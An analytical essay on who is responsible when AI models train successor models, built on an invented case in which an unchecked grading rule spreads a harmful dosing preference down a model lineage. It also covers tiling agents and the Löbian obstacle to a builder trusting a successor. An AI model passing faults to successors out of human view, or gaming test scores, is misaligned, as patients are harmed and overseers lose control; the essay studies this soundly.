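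Porter does not think that a system's independence relieves the people behind it of responsibility. She traces responsibility to those who delegate a task to the system, including the people who use it and those who design and approve it. They can be blameworthy without being negligent if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk. She thinks future systems might become moral agents, but expects them to share responsibility with people, as human delegates sometimes do, and to bear only a small part of it.

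A legislature could also create something like this agent on purpose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes separating the rights and responsibilities that usually come together in a person, so that a court could penalise an AI agent without deciding whether it is conscious. One precedent is maritime law, where a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owners do not appear. If Model 2 had this status, the originators might tell the families to bring their claims against the model. But penalising Model 2 would not show that the originators took proper care, just as selling a ship to pay a claim does not show that its owner did.

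### Whether causes weaken with distance

The originators might instead argue that their contribution has weakened over time. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks that causation weakens in proportion to the number of events it passes through, and that no special kind of event breaks a causal chain. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for a business to lose money today, but so much has happened since that Caesar hardly counts as a cause of the loss.

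If Moore is right, the originators have less of the responsibility that depends on causal contribution as the lineage gets longer. Adding Models 3 and 4 would put more events between the originators and the harm, and so make the originators less of a cause of it.

Beebee (2013) objects in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* that people often see no such fading. They talk readily about the present effects of the Industrial Revolution, and New Zealand has a tribunal that hears Maori claims about government conduct going back to 1840. But Moore thinks causation can fade within a single journey. In his example, a streetcar driver speeds early in a trip and so reaches a spot just as a tree falls there and injures a passenger. Moore considers the speeding too remote to count as a legal cause. Beebee replies that no single measure of fading could give both results.

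She also doubts that anyone can count the events. A wedding is one event, but it contains hymns and vows, and each hymn contains verses. Similarly, a manager may see the training of Model 2 as one event, but it involves an enormous number of small adjustments to the model's numbers. If each adjustment counted, the originators' influence would have almost vanished before Model 1 was finished, whereas it has passed through only a handful of events if we count whole generations. Moore's rule gives no reason to prefer one count to the other.

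Beebee grants that, if causation does fade, we can rank the causes in a single chain without measuring them. Someone who loads a gun is further from the death than the person who fires it. In the same way, the company's decision about Model 1 would be a weaker cause than its decision about Model 3. But a court cannot work out from a ranking whether the earlier decision counts half as much as the later one or a thousandth as much.

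Other philosophers disagree about whether causation has degrees. *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law* (Alexander, 2011) finds that Moore's version of the idea gives counterintuitive results. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends the general idea, partly because people ordinarily ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. The example supports comparing contributions, but it does not show that they shrink with distance. The factory that released more waste would contribute more even if it had released the waste earlier.

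A common objection to fading uses the example of a bomb that lies buried for years before it explodes and injures someone. The delay does not seem to make the person who buried it any less a cause of the injury. The same can be true of an inherited fault. If each model passes the preference on at full strength, the preference may be as dangerous in Model 4 as it was in Model 2.

### Whether the cause of a cause is a cause

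Causation is transitive if, whenever A causes B and B causes C, A also causes C. The philosopher David Lewis defined causation in a way that makes it transitive. If he was right, and each step in the lineage caused the next, then the originators caused the overdoses.

*The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) gives two cases that suggest a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final effect. In one, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but nobody would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. In the other, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on his right hand, so he sets off his bomb with his left. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the button with it caused the explosion. But the bite did not cause the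 explosion, because he would have pressed the button anyway.

Beckers and Vennekens write in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* that most philosophers in this tradition now reject transitivity as a universal rule but want to keep it for ordinary cases. The paper proposes a test for chains where each event would not have happened without the one before. The first event causes the last only if the last would not have happened without the first. The boulder fails this test because the hiker would have survived even if the boulder had never moved.

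Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* explains that a billiard shot causes the last ball in a series of collisions to drop into the pocket, because each ball would have stayed still if the player had not taken the shot. The hospital case works in the same way. Without Model 1's rule, Model 2 would not have learned the preference, and neither would Models 3 and 4. So when each model copies a fault intact, the originators' decision remains one of the causes of the harm.

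A lineage can also resemble the boulder case. Suppose staff had discovered Model 1's rule and been so alarmed that they made every later model ask for a child's weight. The bad rule would have led to the precaution, and the precaution would have protected children, but the originators could not take credit for the children's safety.

The dog bite case has a parallel in a lineage of models. Suppose Model 1's rule merely led Model 2 to train Model 3 on one collection of medical texts instead of another, and both collections gave only adult doses. Model 4 would have recommended harmful doses for children either way, so the rule would have changed how the harm came about without causing it.

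Changing the fault at each step does not always break the causal connection. Halpern gives the example of a student whose A+ gets her into Cornell University, which leads her to move to Ithaca. These events have little in common, but the grade caused the move, because with a lower grade she would have gone elsewhere. Similarly, Model 2 might turn a preference for definite doses into a preference for short answers. Model 3 might turn that into a penalty for warnings, and Model 4 might then fail to mention a dangerous allergy. If none of this would have happened without Model 1's rule, the originators' decision is still one of the causes.

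The alteration may still give them a defence. Some lawyers ask whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is negligent because it might explode. If the can instead cuts someone's toe and they bleed to death, the harm falls outside that risk. A missed allergy warning is a different danger from a wrong dose, but whether it falls outside the risk of leaving the rule unread depends on how broadly we describe that risk. If we describe it as the risk of bad advice from a rule nobody checked, it includes Model 4's mistake.

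A causal chain can also end before somebody else restarts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bomber who lights a fuse beside a prison wall and leaves. The fuse goes out, but a stranger relights it for fun, and the explosion kills a guard. Under the standard doctrine, the bomber did not legally cause the death. If Model 2 had dropped the bad preference and an engineer had knowingly put it back to raise test scores, the engineer would be in much the same position as the stranger. Legislators face a related problem when one firm modifies another's product.

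### Choosing a successor's values

A builder acts before its successor and also influences what the successor will value. Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006), isolates this kind of influence. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the present state of the world and the laws of nature settle everything that will happen. She wants a certain event to occur in 30 years, so she works out how to assemble a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully, judges it best to bring about the event, and does so.

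Mele sets out an argument with two premises: Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made him, and there is no relevant difference between Ernie and anyone else who grows from a zygote in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything, though Mele does not take a side on it. Fischer replies that Ernie can be responsible, since it is hard to see why somebody's intentions 30 years earlier should matter. If an ordinary couple had conceived an identical child in identical surroundings, that child would have acted the same way. Psychologists have tested ordinary people's judgements about manipulated agents like Ernie.

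Mele's argument is about Ernie, but his example also applies to builders. Diana seems responsible for the event whether or not Ernie is. If Ernie is not responsible, she used him as an instrument. If he is, he still did exactly what she made him to do, and his careful thought was part of her plan. Even if his act was free, deliberate and informed, it is hard to believe that it relieves her of responsibility.

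The legal maxim that intended consequences are never too remote fits Diana. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains why the maxim can be fair. Courts usually excuse people for harms they could not foresee, because such harms gave them no reason to act differently. Someone who intends a harm already has a reason to act differently. The maxim has a limit. A man suggests that his uncle take a cruise, hoping that the ship will sink and he will inherit, and the ship does sink. According to the article, the suggestion is not part of a real project to kill the uncle. Diana does have a real project, because her design brings about the result she wants.

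The originators had more influence over Model 2 than the nephew had over the ship, but they lacked Diana's knowledge and intention. No person at the company chose the preference for definite doses. The originators' fault was letting a model make that choice without checking it. Their case would be closer to Diana's if they had told Model 1 to reward confident answers because customers liked them. They still would not have intended any overdoses, but the harm would have come from a value they had chosen.

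If Diana designed Ernie so that he would design another agent, and she could calculate what that agent would do, she would be just as responsible for its conduct as for Ernie's. Real builders cannot predict nearly as well, so ignorance may excuse them. If Model 2 is a responsible agent, it also takes on a builder's duties when it shapes the values of Model 3.

### Parents and grandchildren

People seldom blame anyone for what their grandchildren do. If distance between generations were the reason, the originators could argue that they shouldn't be blamed for what Model 4 does either.

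A better explanation is that parents do not choose their children's values. They teach and set an example, but so do friends and schools, and children can reject all of it when they grow up. Parents also cannot test a child in thousands of situations before the child leaves home, as the company could with Model 2.

People judge parents differently when the parents set out to instil a bad value. JoJo's father shares the blame for his son's cruelty if he raised him to be cruel. Suppose a man trains his son to steal and to teach his own children to do the same, because he wants the family trade to continue. It would not be strange to hold him partly responsible for his granddaughter's thefts. Grandparents usually escape blame for what their grandchildren do because they did nothing like this.

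Respect for grown children is another reason not to blame parents for their crimes. Treating a woman's crimes as her mother's work would deny that the woman can answer for herself. This reason protects the originators only if Model 2 can answer for itself, in which case there is someone else to hold responsible. If it cannot, blaming the originators does not disrespect Model 2.

The comparison helps the originators in one respect, because training is imprecise and a model, like a child, can acquire preferences that nobody chose. But the company, unlike a parent, had the grading rule on file and could have trained Model 2 again.

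The originators would be more like grandparents if they had sold Model 1 to another firm, which then built the later models by its own methods. They would have shaped Model 1 but had no say in how the firm used it to build its successors. The families could still ask what the originators had told the buyer about Model 1's faults.

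## Whether sharing responsibility divides it

The overdoses resulted from decisions by the originators, the approvers, the hospital and its doctors, and from rules that three models wrote. Each of the people involved could argue that their part was small because so many others contributed. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, treats this problem of many hands as one of four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability.

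*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes the problem of many hands as a problem about outcomes that many moral actors caused. On that description, a generation of models that no person supervises adds no moral actors unless the models themselves are moral actors, though everyone at the company can blame those models too.

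*Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) discusses a principle that seems to imply that sharing responsibility does not divide it. The principle is the second rule in "The Rules", a short statement about responsibility for computer systems that began at a meeting in 2010 and had more than 50 signatories from nine countries by 2012. Under this rule, shared responsibility is not a zero-sum game. A person's responsibility "is not reduced simply because more people become involved", and it covers whatever effects that person could reasonably foresee.

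The rule is compatible with Nissenbaum's point. Investigators may struggle to tell which approver missed what, but this does not make any approver less careless. Still, the rule is part of a declaration that people sign, and it comes with little argument. The word "simply" also leaves open whether something that often comes with involving more people, such as duplicated effort or poorer foresight, could reduce a person's responsibility.

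### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern measure an agent's responsibility for an outcome by how far the outcome was from depending on the agent's act. If the act was among the causes, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

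Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have changed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate actually wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

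The scores are lower in the 11–0 vote because the candidate had five votes to spare. The number of voters does not explain the difference, since both elections have 11. The scores add up to 6 in the close election and to a little under 2 in the other, so they are not shares of a fixed amount.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) applies the same formula to a forest fire. Lightning strikes, and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone would have started the fire, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, each has a degree of 1.

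"Responsibility" means less here than in moral philosophy, since nobody thinks that lightning is morally responsible for anything. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. We can therefore give Models 1, 2 and 3 a score without deciding whether any of them is a responsible agent.

### The hospital case in numbers

Neither paper discusses AI systems that build other AI systems. The figures that follow come from applying the formula to the invented hospital case.

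As the case stands, Model 4 would not have recommended the harmful doses if any one of the three earlier models had written a good rule. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and every builder scores 1. Each builder in a lineage of 50 would also score 1 if the fault had to pass through all of them.

The measure also avoids Beebee's objection to Moore about how to count events. The originators score 1 as long as the harm depended on their decision, however finely we divide the training of Model 2.

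Now suppose that the three builders added separate faults, each of which alone was enough to cause the overdoses. Model 1 wrote the rule that favoured definite doses, Model 2 chose training texts that gave only adult doses, and Model 3 penalised answers that mentioned age. The harm would depend on Model 1's rule only if somebody had removed the other two faults, so k is 2 and each builder scores 1/3. Adding more such faults dilutes each builder's score further, to 1/10 with ten faults.

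The measure has an odd consequence if models cannot be responsible agents. The originators' decision to use Model 1's rule unread also scores only 1/3, because the faults that Models 2 and 3 added would have caused the harm anyway. Yet no responsible agent accounts for the other two thirds. The models lower the originators' score as the lightning lowers the arsonist's, and few people would blame the arsonist less because of the lightning. The measure may track how much difference the originators made here, but it is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve.

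The approvers' position is different, because the overdoses required all three of their checks to fail. If a different person was in charge each time, each scores 1, for a total of 3. A fourth careless approver would also score 1, without lowering the other three scores. This is accumulation, and it supports the second of The Rules.

The total is meaningful only if it counts the people who failed. If it counted approvals instead, a manager could raise it to 7 by dividing one approval into five smaller ones, all done by the same careless person, without making anyone more careless.

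An unused backup is harder to assess. Chockler and Halpern, like Kiener, excuse whoever supplied the backup, but their measure may also lower the score of whoever did cause the harm. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if we allow that Billy could have thrown and missed. If we rule that out because he never misses, she scores only 1/2, because the bottle would have broken without her. Her score should hardly depend on Billy's aim, since she did the same thing in both cases.

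### What each party expected

Calculating these scores requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second quantity, the degree of blame, which accounts for what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of the agent's degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

A firing squad shows the difference between degree of responsibility and degree of blame. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

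In a lineage, the uncertainty may be about whether a fault will last. Suppose the originators knew that Model 1's rule was dangerous, and thought the preference had a 0.8 chance of surviving each handover. The chance of it surviving all three handovers from Model 1 to Model 4 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Using Model 1's rule scores 1 if the preference survives and 0 if it dies out, so the degree of blame is also about 0.51. After ten handovers it would be about 0.11.

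The number of generations matters here only because the originators think each handover might remove the fault. If they were certain the fault would survive, their degree of blame would be 1 after ten handovers, the same as after one. If they gave it a 0.99 chance of surviving each handover, their degree of blame would still be about 0.90 after ten. So on these measures, duplicate faults and ignorance can dilute responsibility, but a longer chain does not do so by itself, although in practice longer chains tend to involve more ignorance.

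Expectations about other people can lower blame even more. Suppose each of the three approvers believed that each of the other two had a 0.9 chance of catching a bad rule. An approver who skipped the reading would have put the chance of harm at 0.1 × 0.1, so that approver's degree of blame would be 0.01. If all three reasoned like this, nobody would read the rule, and their degrees of blame would total 0.03, although each scores 1 for responsibility.

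The degree of blame depends on the beliefs used to calculate it, and Chockler and Halpern do not require these to be the agent's own. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about this side effect, so the degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs. A lawyer might reply that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high given the beliefs the doctor should have had.

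Staff who had asked around would have learned that nobody was reading the rules. If they should have known this, they should also have realised that the other two checks would catch nothing. If they should also have suspected the rule itself, their degree of blame rises from 0.01 to nearly 1.

Blame also depends on whether we use beliefs from before or after the harm. Once investigators have traced the overdoses to Model 1's rule, the chance that the preference survived rises from 0.51 to 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used the agent's actual beliefs beforehand, the beliefs the agent should have had, and the agent's beliefs afterwards. If the originators never suspected the rule, these standards give 0, perhaps 0.51, and 1 respectively. Blame of 1 seems too harsh, because it relies on knowledge that nobody had when the originators acted.

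Sometimes investigators cannot trace a fault. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. If the neighbour catches one, the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, because the insecticide accounts for ten of the 30 percentage points. If a bad rule had raised the chance of harmful advice by the same amount, and investigators knew nothing more about the case, the blame for using the rule would also be 1/3. Better records could change that to 0 or 1.

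### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a weakness in their measure. It gives every necessary contribution the full score of 1, so each winning voter in a 100–99 election scores the same as the only voter in a 1–0 election, though many people would feel less responsible in the larger one. The claim that a chain's length alone does not dilute responsibility partly reflects this feature of the measure.

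Chockler and Halpern mention work on a definition of responsibility that would give a different result. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a fixed total among players. The method averages how much difference each player makes on joining, across every order in which the players could join. Under this definition, each person's share would shrink as the number of necessary steps grew. If three approvers each had to miss the fault before harm could occur, each would receive 1/3 of the responsibility, and if ten had to miss it, each would receive 1/10.

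This seems a reasonable way to divide a compensation payment, which is a fixed total. It is less convincing for blame, because an approver who never read the rule would become less blameworthy each time the company hired another approver who didn't read it either. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American injury law that a defendant's responsibility does not fall merely because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. The same principle counts against their own measure, which lowers each party's score when several faults were each enough to cause the injury.

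The formula could also be different. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that in some settings the score should halve with each change needed. Three sufficient faults would then score 1/4 each instead of 1/3. He and Chockler also consider giving more weight to larger contributions. In one example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a score of 1/2 and use weights to make the first person more responsible. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so on their own definition both people should score 1 whatever the weights. Weighting can distinguish between contributions only when they duplicate one another, not when all of them were necessary.

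Another difficulty is deciding whose inaction counts as a cause. Suppose Billy is ill and none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats him. He would have recovered if any one of them had, so all 100 seem to be causes of his continued illness. Halpern avoids this by ranking situations by how normal they are. When testing for causes, we may imagine only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. It is normal for Billy's assigned doctor to treat him and abnormal for someone else's doctor to step in, so only the assigned doctor is a cause.

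The company's staff present the same problem, since hundreds of them might have been able to open the grading rule. If we include norms, only those whose job was to check it would count. But Halpern lists several things that make behaviour normal, including how often it happens and whether it is morally right, and in a lineage these can conflict. By the time Model 4 was in training, nobody had read a grading rule for two generations, so skipping the check was normal in the sense of being common, although it was still wrong. If we rank situations by frequency alone, the approvers' neglect may stop counting as a cause just because it lasted so long. Halpern acknowledges that a person who can choose the ranking can use it to remove any cause they like.

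Moral responsibility also depends on what else an agent could have done and what the agent was trying to do. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) measures blameworthiness by comparing the agent's action with each available alternative. Each alternative gets a figure for how much less likely it would have made the harm, reduced if it would have been more burdensome for the agent than the action taken. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest of these figures.

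Suppose approving the run without reading the rule carried a 0.5 chance of harm, and reading it first would have cut this to 0.1. To allow for cost, we multiply the difference, 0.4, by (N − extra cost)/N, where N is a number we choose that is larger than the cost of any available action. If reading the rule costs 10 units more than not reading it and N is 100, the approver's blameworthiness is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If N is 20, it is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

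Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the size of this reduction is somewhat subjective. They include it because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. We don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death. Spending an afternoon reading a grading rule is a very small sacrifice when the alternative is a risk to patients, so the approvers could not expect much of a reduction.

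Intention is calculated separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act not affected that outcome. The originators would have let Model 1 write the rule even if doing so had no effect on children's doses, so they did not intend the overdoses. They may still be blameworthy, because the measure of blameworthiness does not require intention.

### When everyone expects the others to fail

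The case of separate sufficient faults is more troubling when we consider what each agent could have done instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each has good reason to think the others will overfish anyway, holding back would make almost no difference, so each is only slightly blameworthy. Their individual blame can add up to much less than 1. Yet if we treat them as a single agent, their blameworthiness is close to 1, because together they could easily have saved the fish.

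Something similar could happen to three engineering teams that each supervise one generation. If each team is sure that the others will let through a fault that is enough to cause the harm, correcting its own fault would barely change the chance of harm. Each team's blameworthiness is then near 0, although the earlier measure gave each team 1/3. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that people judge someone both as an individual and as a member of a group, and they leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

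Joint responsibility is one way to resist the conclusion that nobody is much to blame. *Joint responsibility without individual control* (2011) argues that people can be jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them individually controlled. The three teams might be an example. But the paper adds that its agents would not seem individually responsible if causes that are not agents replaced the others. If two of the three faults in a lineage came from unsupervised models, and models are not agents, the remaining team has nobody to be jointly responsible with.

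The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have studied when this kind of shortfall arises. In an early draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they consider the claim that a group can be responsible for something even though none of its members is, which Philip Pettit called a problem of "no hands". They reply that such conclusions are premature, mainly for methodological reasons.

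In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) define a responsibility void as an outcome that results from what several individuals do but for which none of them is responsible. They call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, only a dictatorship, in which one person settles the result, can rule out both voids and fragmentation.

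Suppose three people review Model 4 for accuracy, safety for children, and privacy, and the company releases it if a majority passes it on each criterion. Anna thinks it fails on accuracy, Ben on safety, and Carla on privacy, and each passes it on the other two. The model passes on every criterion by two votes to one, so the company releases it, even though all three reviewers think it is unfit. Anna and Carla are responsible for the finding that it was safe, and Ben and Carla for the finding that it was accurate, but it is much harder to say who is responsible for the release.

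The company could give one reviewer the final say. The families would then know whom to ask, but the company would lose the protection of several people who can each spot a different problem. The proof concerns people who decide something together, so it applies to the panel that reviews a single model. It does not show that builders who act one after another must face the same choice.

### Answering for a gap

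In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) reach a more encouraging result for agents who act in turn. They call an agent responsible for a harm if the agent could have prevented it, whatever anyone else did afterwards. If a harm occurs that nobody could have prevented in this way, there is a responsibility gap. They then ask whether somebody could have prevented the gap.

Jiang and Naumov give the example of three factories, A, B and C, on a river. Each has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. The factories decide in that order whether to dump it, and each knows what the earlier ones did. If only C dumps, C is responsible, because it could have saved the fish by holding back. If A holds back but B dumps, nobody is responsible in this sense. B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because C might still have dumped, and C could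 not save the fish once B had dumped. But if B had held back, either the fish would have lived or C would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov therefore call B second-order responsible, meaning that B is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for killing the fish.

If A dumps, nobody is responsible at the first or second order. A is then third-order responsible, because by not dumping it could have ensured that someone would be responsible at a lower order for any harm. Jiang and Naumov prove that, in general, if agents act in turn, once each, and some combination of their choices would have avoided the harm, then somebody is responsible at some order no higher than the number of agents.

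The result means that responsibility need not disappear as generations are added to a lineage, even when every builder can introduce a fatal fault that nobody can later remove. In that situation, if the originators introduce such a fault, their order of responsibility equals the number of builders. The order does not measure how much blame they deserve. Factory A poured in more than enough poison to kill the fish, and it would be strange to blame it less than factory C merely because two other factories might have done the same.

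The three approaches can disagree about the same facts. Suppose A holds back, and B and C both dump their poison. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, B and C score 1/2 each, because either load was enough. Under a theory of group responsibility, B and C are responsible together, since they could have agreed to hold back. Jiang and Naumov worry that this lets each of them blame the other. Under their own account, only B is responsible, even though C's only excuse for dumping was that B had gone first.

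Jiang and Naumov's more everyday example is closer to the hospital case. A conference receives a paper that nobody reviews. An assigned reviewer would be responsible, but if the chair never assigned one, the chair is second-order responsible. Similarly, the approvers might say that reading the grading rule was never their job, and whoever designed the approval process would then have to answer for not assigning it to anyone. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* makes a related point without the formal logic, and agrees with Johnson that people would have chosen such a gap in responsibility.

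The theorem's standard of responsibility fits ordinary blame poorly in one respect. It includes the control condition but leaves out most of the knowledge condition. In the hospital case, the last approver could have guaranteed that Model 4 did no harm by refusing the training run, so there is no responsibility gap under this standard. But the approver would have had the same power to refuse if the rule had been perfectly hidden and every test had come back clean. Braham and van Hees use a less demanding test of control, based on whether someone failed to take the action that was most effective in preventing the outcome, but it doesn't require knowledge of the danger either.

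The theorem also guarantees only that some agent will be responsible, not that the agent will be a person. If Model 2 takes factory B's place and adds a fatal fault to a sound design, the second-order responsibility falls on Model 2. Anyone who thinks that models cannot be responsible would have to treat Model 2 as part of the environment, like the weather, and the theorem does not cover harms that depend on the environment. People might then be responsible only if they could have prevented the harm whatever the models did. If the only certain way to prevent it was never to build Model 1, the originators would be responsible simply for building it, however careful they were.

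## What a builder can know about its successor

Under Jiang and Naumov's theorem, the originators can be responsible simply for building Model 1, because the result doesn't depend on what they knew. Most people would want to know what the originators knew before blaming them. However, researchers who study self-improving AI have described mathematically some of the limits on what any builder can know about a system more capable than itself.

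### Approving a design without predicting its choices

The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did. But as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* (2016), they had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they understood how it searched through possible moves.

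An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to rely on more general reasons for trusting its successor. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. It introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, expected utility maximisation, cannot represent such reasoning. In a standard version of that model, the agent plans by working backwards from its last decision, so it must work out every later choice before it makes the first one, which leaves nothing for a smarter successor to do.

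The principle excuses the company less than it might hope. Anyone who had read Model 1's grading rule could have seen that it would train a model to name a dose without asking for the patient's weight, just as Deep Blue's programmers could see that it would try to win. The reader would not have needed to predict a particular dose or to know as much about medicine as Model 4.

### The Löbian obstacle

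A proof of safety would be the strongest general reason to trust a successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether a builder could produce such a proof when it and its successor reason in the same way. "Tiling" refers to a property that repeats from one agent to the next, like a tile across a floor.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through the problem with a simple agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests better ones. It does not fully trust this component, so every suggestion must come with a proof that the action is expected to do at least as well as the default. The proof must follow from a fixed set of axioms, which logicians call a theory. The agent acts on the suggestion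 if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default action.

An outside observer can see why this design is fairly safe. If the theory proves only true statements, the agent will never choose an action that it should expect to do worse than the default.

Suppose the agent wants to build a successor with the same design and the same theory. It must prove that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's default action would. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take that default or do something the theory proves to be at least as good. If the successor takes the default, the requirement is met. Otherwise, the agent must infer "this action is at least as good" from "there is a proof that this action is at least as good".

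That step requires the builder to assume that whatever the theory proves is true. Logicians write this assumption as □φ → φ, where φ is any statement and □φ means that the theory can prove φ. The outside observer could simply assume this, but the builder has to prove it from the theory's own axioms. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that a consistent theory of this kind can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can already prove.

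If the theory could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Its proofs would be worthless, because it could prove that any action open to the successor, however disastrous, is at least as good as the default.

The builder can still rely on the successor's proofs when it can prove the same results itself. But that would mean working through the successor's decisions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. So if the builder uses a standard theory, this argument does not allow it to approve even an unchanged copy of itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

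### The button that nobody presses

A builder that trusts its successor anyway may put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. The agent can press the button now, or leave itself unchanged and decide again at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

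Something similar could happen at the company. Suppose staff agree that somebody should read the grading rules at some point, and it does not matter which generation they start with. Before Model 2's training, they put it off because they expect the staff who approve Model 3 to either read the rules or have a good reason to wait. The staff who approve Model 3 expect the same of those who approve Model 4. Each delay seems reasonable to people who trust their colleagues. A deadline would solve the problem, because whoever reached it could not leave the job to later staff.

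*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a dilemma for builders. They need some trust in their successors, but the strongest ways of providing it lead to contradictions, and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

### Trust that runs out

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be the standard axioms of set theory. T1 adds the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. A builder that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 assumes that whatever T6 proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T5. The seventh successor uses T0 and cannot approve any successor by this method.

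If the hospital lineage worked this way, Model 1 would have to start with at least T3. If it started with exactly T3, Model 4 would use T0 and could not approve a Model 5. Starting higher would allow more generations, but each would use up a level, however well it was built.

Builders would eventually be unable to vouch for their successors, but the originators' responsibility would not necessarily end there. The originators would know from the beginning how many generations their method could cover. If they let the lineage continue past that point without some other check, they could hardly claim to be surprised by the loss of assurance.

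Yudkowsky reports a theorem from a 2013 workshop that counts against using an infinite series of theories to avoid the problem. If each theory in the series proves that the next one is sound, all of them are true only of strange number systems, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Such a theory might prove that somebody presses the button after some number of steps, even though nobody presses it after any ordinary number of steps. Yudkowsky calls this result the Procrastination Theorem.

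Fallenstein and Soares describe a better partial remedy, which also uses an infinite series of theories. Each theory justifies trust in the next only for claims that a computer could check case by case, such as the claim that the AI does not destroy the world at any step. An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. In the hospital case, a builder could rely on its successor's proof that no later model will ever name a child's dose without knowing the child's weight. It could not rely on a proof that somebody will eventually read the rule, because no finite number of checks could show that claim to be false.

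*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) changes what the builder has to establish by replacing truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. It also explains why a successor that only thinks is easier to approve than one that acts. The builder can consider the judgements of a successor that only thinks one at a time, but if the successor acts, the builder must endorse in advance every judgement it might make. The company could have used this difference by having Model 1 propose a grading rule for a person to check, but the rule went straight into training.

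*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief. It argues that the rules behind most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy lead to contradictions once agents can reason about themselves.

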